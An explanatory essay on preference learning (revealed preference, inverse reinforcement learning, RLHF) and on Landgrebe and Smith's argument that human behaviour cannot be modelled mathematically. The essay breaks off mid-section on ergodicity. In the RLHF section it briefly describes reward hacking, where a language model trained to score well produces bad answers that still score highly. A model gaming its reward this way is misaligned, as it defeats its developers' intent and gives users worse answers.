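# If human behaviour resists mathematical modelling, can preferences be learned from it?

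## What does it mean to learn preferences from behaviour?

Preference learning is the practice of inferring what people want from what they do, and especially from what they choose. Economists have practised it since the 1930s on records of what people buy. AI researchers now practise it on driving routes, on demonstrations for robots, and on judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, rests on it, since for many tasks nobody knows how to write the goal down in code. (Try stating, in numbers, what makes an egg well scrambled.)

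Some critics think learning preferences from behaviour is impossible in principle. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for instance, argue that no mathematical model can capture human behaviour, and anything learned from behaviour by these methods is a mathematical model. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the methods assume about people and what they produce.

### Preference, utility and reward

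The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as when someone prefers X to Y. Liking coffee more than tea is a preference in this sense, but simply liking coffee is not. Theorists usually add two conditions. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two options, even if she ranks them as equal. Transitivity requires that if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she also ranks X at least as high as Z.

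When both conditions hold, a utility function can usually represent the ranking. It gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 2 for coffee and 1 for tea represent the same ranking as 200 and −5. Economists use gambles to measure strength of preference. If someone is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water, their utility for tea is halfway between their utilities for the other two.

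AI researchers represent preferences with a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how good it is. These numbers are added up over time, usually with later ones discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now. Adding up rewards over time lets a reward function describe someone who puts up with a dull road because of where it leads.

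### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she reveals a preference for tea. For this to work, her choices must be consistent. The minimum requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who picks X when Y is available never picks Y over X from another set that contains both.

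The weak axiom does not rule out cycles. Suppose a person takes tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over juice on Tuesday, and juice over tea on Wednesday. She has never reversed herself on any pair, yet no single ranking fits all three choices. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom in 1950 to exclude such cycles, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies a generalised version of the axiom (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). But *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) stresses that finite data can be coherent and still fit several orderings. For example, someone who takes tea over coffee and tea over juice has not revealed how she ranks coffee against juice.

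Sensible people can also fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but who leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest's preference between tea and home seems to have reversed, but this is reasonable because the extra option changed what staying for tea meant. A theorist can keep the axiom by describing the options more finely ("tea with a friend who keeps cocaine"), but if she does this freely enough, no choice could violate it.

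### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, applies a similar idea to behaviour that unfolds over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns high reward. IRL instead starts from demonstrations, which record the situations someone was in and what she did in each, and returns a reward function that would explain them.

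Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps of a standard version, maximum-entropy IRL. The researcher lists features that might matter to the demonstrator, such as minutes, hills or traffic, and guesses a weight for each. The reward for an action is the weighted sum of its features. The algorithm then

1. works backwards to find how good each action is in each situation, counting what follows from it;
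2. turns these values into choice probabilities, giving each action a probability in proportion to *e* raised to its value, so that better actions are likelier but never certain;
3. works out how much of each feature a person who chose in this way would run up on average;
4. compares those averages with the demonstrations, shifts the weights to shrink the gap, and starts again.

For example, a cyclist has two equally long routes to work, one flat and one that climbs 100 metres. She takes the flat route on 75% of days, so she climbs 25 metres a day on average. With a starting weight of zero on climbing, the model predicts that she will take each route equally often and climb 50 metres a day on average. Fitting the model lowers the weight until the predicted average is 25 metres, which requires the flat route to be three times as likely as the hilly one. Since *e* to the power 1.10 is about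 3, the hilly route must be worth 1.10 less than the flat one, or about 0.011 less per metre of climb.

Many patterns of behaviour would match the averages. The name comes from the rule for choosing among them, which is to take the most random one because it assumes the least beyond what the data require. Rawat and Rust note that this gives the same weights as maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method of picking the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

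*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, compares copying an expert's routes through a city with applying IRL to them, and calls IRL the more generalisable approach. A copied route is no help when a road on it is closed, but a reward function that penalises delay can still rank the detours. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. However, more than one reward function will fit any such record of behaviour, and better algorithms alone do not remove this difficulty.

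Step 2 contains the assumption about human beings, and it already allows for erratic behaviour. Without that allowance, a single day on the hilly route would refute the model, because in the basic theory an optimal agent does the same thing every time it is in the same state. Economists assume that passing influences, which the person feels but the researcher cannot see, raise or lower the value of each option. If these shocks follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities in step 2 can be derived from them. IRL researchers reach the same formula by assuming instead that the agent gets a bonus for varied behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, when the shocks and the bonus are suitably scaled, no record of choices could show which assumption is right.

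So people can be unpredictable from one day to the next without undermining IRL, though the method does need their unpredictability to be fairly regular. The standard version assumes that the shocks are independent from one moment to the next and come from a distribution of known shape. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and say they are made largely for ease of computation. These assumptions are a better target for objections to IRL than unpredictability itself.

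### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Demonstrations are of little use for tasks that people can judge better than they can perform. People cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score, as Rawat points out, but they can say which of two paragraphs is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could train agents without a hand-written reward function, and Ouyang and colleagues set out the usual three-stage procedure for language models in 2022.

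In the first stage, developers fine-tune a language model on a small set of good answers. Next the model produces pairs of answers to the same prompts, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

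The difference d is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. With equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. With a difference of 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Conversely, if people choose A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10, the same as the difference between the cyclist's two routes. The two figures match because the formula in step 2 of IRL reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options.

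Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. These differences also add up. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C about 88% of the time, even if no one has been asked to compare the two. The model cannot fit a cycle. If people chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time, the best fit would give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Rawat notes that the model assumes more about people than the revealed-preference axioms do.

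Fitting a reward model means minimising its total loss over all comparisons. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. When 75 people out of 100 choose A over B, the total loss is lowest when A scores 1.10 above B, so the model can fit disagreement by using a smaller gap. But the gap is 1.10 whether three people in four always prefer A or everyone prefers A three times in four. One score per answer cannot distinguish these cases, so Rawat warns against reading a score pooled from many people as a neutral "human preference".

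In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power of its score divided by the penalty weight, then rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 2.7 at a penalty weight of 1, and by 7.4 at a weight of 0.5. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and training a language model to score well can produce bad answers with high scores ("reward hacking"). Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the algebra of the ideal solution to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

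RLHF draws on a narrow range of human behaviour, namely labellers' choices between two texts on a screen. A thesis that human lives are unpredictable may or may not apply to those choices.

### Where human comparisons are still in use

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, for example against a known solution. For open-ended work, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and a second language model scores the answer on each one. Language models can also replace human labellers. In Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its own answers against a short list of written principles, and AI-generated comparisons replace human labels for harmlessness. In a related method, an off-the-shelf language model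 labels the pairs. Rawat observes that the preferences in the data then come from whatever did the labelling rather than from a sample of people.

When no program can check a model's answers, researchers often use human choices to train the system that grades them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both a rubric writer and a judge on pairwise preference data, and rewards them for predicting which answer was preferred. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) similarly trains a rubric generator for long research reports, mainly on human preferences, with a language model's quality scores as a supplement. The generated rubrics predicted which report readers preferred about 65% of the time, a modest figure, while general rubrics written by people did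 little better than chance.

The big developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could include AI comparisons as well as human ones. Anthropic also uses written principles, such as the hard constraints in Claude Sonnet 5's Constitution.

### Prediction, preference and acceptable action

People use these methods for three purposes, which are easy to confuse. One is to predict what a person will do, which requires only regularities in behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that an economist can summarise past choices, and a machine-learning researcher can imitate them, without assuming that anyone was pursuing a goal.

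Another aim is to find out what the person wants, which becomes important when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour alone could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax regimes. They found that a lower tax on cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions. Nobody had observed that regime, so the conclusion depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

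How far this second purpose differs from the first depends on what a preference is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ongoing dispute about that. Behaviourists hold that preferences are just patterns in actual or possible choices, so someone who could predict every choice, including those in situations that never arise, would have nothing left to discover. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, help to produce choices, so a perfect predictor could still be wrong about what a person wants. A preference is also not the same thing as the person's own good, since people sometimes choose out of concern for others or from principle.

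The third purpose is to build a system that acts acceptably, which is possible even with a surprising amount of error. In one of Rawat's simulations, a worker weighs wages against amenities while looking for a job, and a program learns from comparisons between possible careers. Direct preference optimisation reached about 95% of the best attainable result, though it picked the best action in only 57% of situations. Rawat gave the simulated worker a fixed utility function, so the result is not evidence that real people have one. But it does show that a system can serve someone well without knowing exactly what they would choose.

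Landgrebe and Smith's thesis bears most directly on prediction. Whether, and how much, it threatens each of the three purposes depends on what that purpose requires from a theory of human behaviour. Building a navigation app requires far less from such a theory than justifying a claim to know what the app's users want out of life.

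## Why do some argue that human behaviour cannot be modelled mathematically?

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, is the fullest recent defence of this view. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher who works on how to organise scientific data. They argue that the human brain is too complex for any mathematical model to predict, so computers can never match human intelligence. They are arguing against the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as intelligent as people or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

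Those who argue that human behaviour cannot be modelled mathematically believe that mental events are physical events in the brain and obey physical laws. They argue that nobody can turn those laws into equations that predict what a brain will do.

### The argument step by step

Slightly shortened, the argument in the book's foreword runs as follows:

- A1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
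- A2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1. Emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
- B2. No one can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So no one can emulate it in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

A1 is part of the definition of AGI, and B4 and C follow from the earlier steps. That leaves A2, B1, B2 and B3 to defend.

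B1 rests on a distinction between describing a system and predicting it. Landgrebe and Smith point out that plain English is enough to describe how a parrot forages. Predicting what the parrot will do requires a causal model, which they hold has to be mathematical. Computers can only run mathematical models, so a computer could not simulate the brain without a predictive model of it.

Critics doubt A2, the claim that emulation is the only way. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulating a process (following its steps in detail) from simulating it (getting the same results by any route). He thinks simulation is enough for most AI researchers, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review with the same title as the book,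 adds that engineers can build things they cannot model. Saba argues that no known mathematics can model the behaviour of programs in the language LISP that rewrite themselves as they run, even though ordinary computers run them.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes copying one individual from producing another of the same type. No one can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, even if no one could make an exact digital copy of you, someone might still build a new system with human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith sometimes seem to mean copying an individual. Rapaport cites a passage where they say that explaining the mind would require understanding individual human beings, down to the functions of their cells, and not just general types.

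### What makes a system complex

In Landgrebe and Smith's usage, "complex" does not mean "complicated". A clock may have hundreds of parts, but explicit equations capture how it behaves, so it belongs with what they call logic systems. Simon lists the seven properties that they ascribe to complex systems:

1. Evolutionary character: elements come and go, and new kinds of element or interaction can appear.
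2. Element-dependent interactions: elements play different roles, as proteins do in a cell, and the roles can change. In a Newtonian system, by contrast, mass and velocity are enough to chart every interaction.
3. Force overlay: all four basic forces of physics are typically at work together.
4. Non-ergodicity: averaging over the states a system could be in does not predict the path it will take.
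5. Drivenness: a reliable supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
6. Context-dependence: the border between the system and its environment keeps shifting, and so does the range of states the system can occupy.
7. Chaos: small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Some of these properties clearly bear on preferences. A woman who has just had her first child may care about things that played no part in her earlier choices, which is the kind of change that the first and sixth properties describe. Force overlay matters less. All four forces may be at work in her body, but it is hard to see how that makes her preferences, such as a liking for tea, more difficult to learn.

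Simon doubts that the brain has all seven properties, since researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain. Rapaport's objection is more basic. Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as those that no one can model well enough for reliable technological use, which makes B2 true almost by definition. The argument then depends entirely on B3, because whether people are complex in this sense is the question in dispute. Rapaport also notes that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook is Landgrebe and Smith's main source on complex systems, reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and call them algorithmic.

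### How good a model has to be

B2 allows for models of complex systems, as long as the models are not both "synoptic" and "adequate". Landgrebe and Smith define the two words together, by purpose, as describing models that would let engineers build AI that meets the requirements for emulating intelligence. "Synoptic" suggests a view of the whole system, and "adequate" suggests a standard of accuracy, but it is unclear how high that standard is.

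Simon takes the phrase to mean that the model's predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. A weather forecast can then be adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella today but not for choosing a wedding date next summer. Rapaport thinks that in practice Landgrebe and Smith mean "perfect". When they discuss self-driving cars, for example, they ask for the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers fall far short of that, and Rapaport suggests comparing the number of serious accidents instead.

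Landgrebe and Smith demand such accuracy partly because an AGI would have to act in a world that contains other complex systems, such as weather and stock markets. They argue that a machine would need adequate models of these systems to cope as people do. Simon replies that people do not cope all that well with hurricanes or market crashes, and that when they do cope, they rely on rough approximations, including computer models. A machine can use rough approximations too, and where these are not enough, people cannot cope either, so it would be odd to demand more of the machine.

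Landgrebe and Smith think the human brain can respond suitably to a new situation without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They would not accept that people and machines are in the same position, because a person may manage without a mathematical model, while a computer has nothing else to rely on. Human success shows that acting well does not require complete knowledge, but it does not show that a computer's partial model would be good enough.

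### Impossible in principle or only for now?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with present technology, impossible under the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible. They claim that modelling a complex system is mathematically impossible, and compare it to solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

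Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of B2, whereas there is a proof for the halting problem. They survey known methods, from neural networks to entropy models, and give reasons why each one fails on complex systems. At most, this shows that no one can model such systems with present mathematics. Rapaport points out that they sometimes put it that way themselves, as when they say that the central nervous system defies "any existing form of mathematics".

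They consider the possibility of new mathematics, but say it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who concluded that it would never come. Rapaport considers citing them an appeal to authority. Saba finds the argument about known mathematics convincing but remarks that "never" is a very long time. Simon is unsure that approximation has reached its limits even now. Most problems with three or more bodies pulling on one another cannot be solved exactly, but NASA still steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid.

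The possibility of new mathematics does little to support preference learning, which developers already use. If present methods could not capture what people want, the reward models in today's chatbots would be flawed regardless of later discoveries. A defence of preference learning therefore has to be based on what partial models can do.

### Reward and morality

Two chapters of the book come closer to preference learning than the main argument does. Chapter 3 includes, in Simon's words, a "critique of reward-optimization conceptions of intelligence". Landgrebe and Smith distinguish a basic intelligence, which people share with higher animals, from a uniquely human kind that is tied to language. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) describes the human kind as the capacity to step back from one's surroundings and see oneself, other people and things as objects with their own properties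 and causal powers. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the definition of intelligence used in AI research captures neither kind. They accept that reinforcement learning can beat people at Go, but attribute this to the game's fixed rules and confined setting.

This is an objection to a theory of what intelligence is. Someone can reject the idea that intelligence consists in earning reward and still use a reward function to summarise which routes a cyclist prefers. To argue against inverse reinforcement learning, critics would have to show that people's choices cannot be summarised this way, which is a separate claim.

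Landgrebe and Smith argue in Chapter 11 that machines cannot emulate moral behaviour. Part of the reason, they explain in their introduction, is that nobody can collect representative samples of human ethics to train a neural network on. This challenges preference learning more directly, because a reward model learns from a sample of human judgements. If the moral situations people face next year are unlike any in the sample, the model may score the options badly.

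However, Landgrebe and Smith said the same about conversation. They held in the book that no one could even begin to gather enough data to train a network to respond suitably to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport wrote in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond suitably, though without understanding what it was saying. So the lack of a representative sample did not prevent useful conversation, and it may not prevent useful learning about values. But mistakes about values could be harder to spot, because any reader would notice a garbled sentence but might miss slightly callous advice.

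### What the 2026 paper adds

Landgrebe and Smith (October 2026) restate their argument in terms of ergodicity in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Machine learning relies on the assumption that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data, and they hold that this is never true of data that human intelligence generates.

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy, and some AI researchers infer that a network could represent intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith reply that these theorems do not show that training would find the right network, and that they assume there is a fixed function to approximate. In preference learning, that function would be a stable rule for scoring a person's options, and people may not have one.

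The other objection relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith call this a conjecture. They say that even if it is true, simulating a brain would require its equations of motion and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and that nobody can obtain either.

In this reply they grant that partial models of complex systems exist, giving the example of the large language model, which captures mostly correct syntax. Elsewhere in the paper they write that mathematics can model complex systems "only partially, approximately, and for limited purposes". The book had already made exceptions for models of some features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act in the body. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, similarly allow for predictive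 models of small portions of reality, but they deny that anyone can model the total behaviour of a system such as the brain.

The rest of the paper criticises the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. For example, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions, presumably because these were in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that high scores are poor evidence of general ability, but add that flaws in the tests do not prove their own thesis either.

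OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a computer-checked version. Contamination cannot explain this success, because the models had no earlier solution to copy. The result is evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training. It does not show that machines can model people, because mathematical proof follows strict rules and human life mostly does not.

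Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking members of the public which of two anonymous answers they prefer, much as developers ask labellers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They cite evidence that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, and that models became overfitted to the Arena. In their view, such rankings measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, rather than how useful the model would be in long and consequential work.

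This complaint may well be right, and it is a good reason not to equate votes with what people want on reflection. But a company can tune a model to please voters only if their votes follow learnable patterns. So if the complaint is right, at least one narrow kind of human choice is fairly predictable.

### People as open systems

The economist Friedrich Hayek drew a milder conclusion from similar premises. In his Nobel lecture, he contrasted physics with fields such as economics that study "essentially complex phenomena". He argued that researchers in those fields can get quantitative data on only some of the aspects that matter. Even with a correct theory, they would lack some of the data needed to apply it.

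Hayek thought that useful substitutes for full explanation and exact forecasting were still possible. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* describes his two, "explanations of the principle" and "pattern predictions". For instance, an economist who knows that the government has capped the price of bread below its cost can predict shortages, but not which families will go without. Hayek counted theoretical psychology among the sciences with this limitation.

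The philosopher Paul Cilliers reached a similar position by considering the boundaries of complex systems. These systems are open, which means they constantly exchange energy, matter or information with their surroundings, so anyone who describes one has to decide what to leave out. His paper *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* concludes that knowledge of such systems is always limited, because understanding them requires reducing their complexity. Cilliers does not object to modelling them, however, and accepts that a computer might reproduce a system's behaviour without anyone fully understanding the system.

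*On Paul Cilliers' approach to complexity* reports that Cilliers, one of the main philosophers of complexity, preferred neural networks to systems of explicit rules because networks store what they learn in patterns of connections and cope better with contradictory information. The paper argues that this preference was inconsistent with his view that every model of a complex system is provisional. Either way, he recommended the kind of model that developers now train on human comparisons.

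In *Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2021) applies these ideas to people. She argues that people are always unfinished, and that what they do depends on their bodies, their histories and one another. Following Cilliers, she holds that a perfect model of a person would have to be as complex and unpredictable as the person, so more data and faster computers would not make precise prediction possible. However, she says she does not oppose all prediction. Habits and social conventions create some stability, and under certain conditions a model may predict a person's "general dynamics".

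According to Birhane, how good a model is depends on its purpose. She repeats an example of three models of a human being: a portrait that helps someone remember a friend, a shop mannequin that helps sell clothes, and a pig that helps students learn biology. She argues that choosing a purpose and deciding what to leave out are value judgements, and that companies usually make them without consulting the people they model.

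She also warns that predictions can change what they predict. Recommendation systems predict what people like and then shape what they see, which partly shapes what they come to like. Saba finds the same loop in Landgrebe and Smith's argument, in which self-driving cars trained on today's traffic would change that traffic. A system that learned preferences perfectly from last year's behaviour could therefore help make its own data out of date.

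### The argument against preference learning

Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns AGI, so it takes some additions to turn it against preference learning. In outline, inferring preferences requires a model of the person, no adequate model is possible, and so no one can infer preferences. Spelled out so that the conclusion follows, the argument is:

| Step | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
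| 1 | Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour requires an adequate and synoptic model of that person. | Added, by analogy with B1 |
| 2 | A person is a complex system. | Landgrebe and Smith, B3 |
| 3 | No one can build an adequate and synoptic model of a complex system. | Landgrebe and Smith, B2 |
| 4 | So no one can infer a person's preferences from behaviour. | Added; follows from steps 1 to 3 |

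The weak point is step 1. The cyclist who takes the flat route to work on 75% of days has an enormously complex nervous system, and the model that gives a weight to each metre of climb leaves out nearly all of it, along with her memories, her job and her cells. The model may still predict how often she would take a slightly steeper road, which is all a route planner needs.

Step 1 would be more plausible if it required only *some* model of the person. Every method of preference learning assumes something about how people choose, such as the rule linking scores to choices in the Bradley–Terry model. But step 3 would then no longer apply, because Landgrebe and Smith accept partial models for limited purposes, and a reward model is such a model. The argument looks convincing only if "model" means a rough sketch in step 1 and a complete account in step 3.

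A defender could reply that preferences cannot be separated from the rest of a person. Landgrebe and Smith stress that human behaviour depends on the whole system working together, and choices often make sense only in a wide context. Suppose a guest turns down a glass of wine. She may dislike wine, be pregnant, or be driving home, and a system that recorded only the refusal could easily infer the wrong reason. The example shows that a partial model can be badly wrong, but not that only a complete model could be right, since one further fact, such as her car keys being on the table, might be enough to explain her refusal.

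Simon's distinction between individuals and types helps the case for AGI but is less useful here. An AGI need not resemble anyone in particular, but an assistant that books Anna's holidays has to learn what Anna likes, and a model of a typical traveller might get that wrong. A defender of preference learning has to rely instead on Simon's point about approximate models. The assistant could be useful without predicting Anna's choices exactly, just as a forecaster can usefully track one hurricane without predicting the minute of landfall. Standard reward models for chatbots are closer to models of a type, since they pool the judgements of many labellers.

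Because engineers often build things they do not understand, an anonymous reviewer on Astral Codex Ten suggests that the points about complexity in Landgrebe and Smith's book might show that AI alignment is impossible, rather than AI itself. The reviewer concludes that it will never be possible to formally guarantee that intelligent systems are safe. That is a serious limitation if true, but a system could still learn people's preferences without such a guarantee, just as a doctor can find out what a patient wants from treatment without being able to prove that she has understood him.

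Another version of the argument does not rely on step 1. In this version, a partial model can fit a person's past choices, but it will fail when her circumstances or values change, because the past was never a fair sample of the future. This is the central claim of the 2026 paper, and it would apply to a route planner as much as to a copy of the brain. Whether it succeeds depends on what non-ergodicity implies about learning from the past, and on how quickly people change compared with how often a system can ask them again.

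## Does non-ergodicity prevent learning from past behaviour?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human behaviour is non-ergodic, past choices are never a fair sample of future ones. Whether this follows depends on what "non-ergodic" means, and people often use the word in several senses.

### Two kinds of average

A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity X that takes the values x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, this means that

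(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n → E[X] as n grows

A process is ergodic if its time average, found by following one case for a long time, equals its ensemble average, found by looking at many cases at one moment. Dice are ergodic, because a million throws of one die and one throw each of a million dice both average about 3.5. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if smoking were ergodic, everybody in a population with 20% smokers would smoke for 20% of their life, which is not the case.

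Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes everything she owns on each of a series of coin tosses. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets as many heads as tails loses about 5% a round, because one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p. Only about 14% of players finish ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

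This game is non-ergodic but easy to model. Its rules fit in two sentences, and anyone who watched a single player could learn the multipliers within a few rounds and the odds soon after. Whether the game is ergodic also depends on which quantity one averages. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that in games of this type the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. Here it averages −0.053 a round, both for one player over time and for many players at once. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack recurrent patterns. If they are right, the obstacle to modelling is the lack of recurrent patterns rather than non-ergodicity.

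Peters and others have built a research programme, ergodicity economics, on cases like this one. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) proposes that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth, whereas in standard theory they maximise expected utility. The two theories often predict the same choices. If gambles multiply wealth, a growth-maximiser chooses exactly as someone with logarithmic utility would, and if gambles add or subtract fixed sums, she chooses as someone whose utility is proportional to wealth would. Standard theory can therefore explain equally well why a sensible person refuses Peters's gamble.

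The utility and growth-maximising accounts predict different behaviour when the type of gamble changes. If a utility function describes a person, it should stay the same from one gamble to the next, whereas a growth-maximiser should become more cautious when gambles multiply her wealth instead of adding to or subtracting from it. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) compared the two types of gamble experimentally and found that people did become more cautious, to roughly the degree that maximises growth. An economist can reply that utility may vary with the setting, though this makes the standard theory harder to refute. Whichever explanation is right, a system that had learned people's caution from the additive gambles would have underestimated it in the multiplicative ones.

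### Non-ergodic, non-stationary, chaotic or shifted?

Four ideas tend to run together in arguments about learning from the past:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-ergodic | The average along one history can differ from the average over all histories | Some people like tea all their lives and others never do |
| Non-stationary | The statistical properties change with time | A woman gradually goes off tea |
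| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones | Weather |
| Distribution shift | The training data differ from the data in use | Developers train a model on students' choices and offer it to pensioners |

Definitions of ergodicity vary between fields. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that psychologists require an ergodic process to be both stationary and homogeneous, where homogeneous means that every person has the same statistical properties. On this definition, a person who changes with age breaks ergodicity, and so does a population of people who never change but differ from one another. If we want to learn what Anna likes and the data come from her, it doesn't matter that she differs from Ben, but it may matter a great deal that she has changed since last year.

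Wealth outside the casino often has both problems. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) notes that a person's wealth is not usually even stationary, because it tends to grow or shrink rather than fluctuate around a long-run average.

Chaos, by contrast, is compatible with ergodicity. A standard example starts with a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Two sequences whose starting points differ by one ten-millionth are almost unrelated after about 25 steps, yet for nearly every starting point the long-run average is 0.5. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast particular events far ahead, but their frequencies may still be easy to learn. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, mention that Norbert Wiener argued along these lines about the weather. In the paper where he laid out the idea of sensitive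 dependence on starting conditions, Wiener also held that forecasters do not need a full model of the atmosphere's dynamics. Likewise, a waiter may not know what a regular customer will order on a particular day next March, but still know that she usually has the fish.

### Does non-ergodic behaviour mean changed data?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the claim that when a non-ergodic process produces the data, the data a model receives in use have a different distribution from its training data.

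A counterexample shows that this does not follow. Suppose that half the people in a town choose tea each morning with a probability of 0.8 and coffee otherwise, the other half choose tea with a probability of 0.2, and nobody ever changes. Suppose we follow one person chosen at random. Before we know which group she belongs to, the probability that she will have tea is 0.5 every morning. The process is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time. But her long-run average will be 0.8 or 0.2, not 0.5, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition.

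The town's average of 0.5 doesn't match any resident's rate, but it is easy to learn an individual's rate by watching her. Each tea she drinks multiplies the odds that she is a tea-lover by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), and each coffee divides them by four. After seven teas and three coffees, the odds are 256 to 1. An observer who didn't know about the two groups could count her drinks instead. After 100 mornings, the share of teas would usually be within 0.08 of her true rate.

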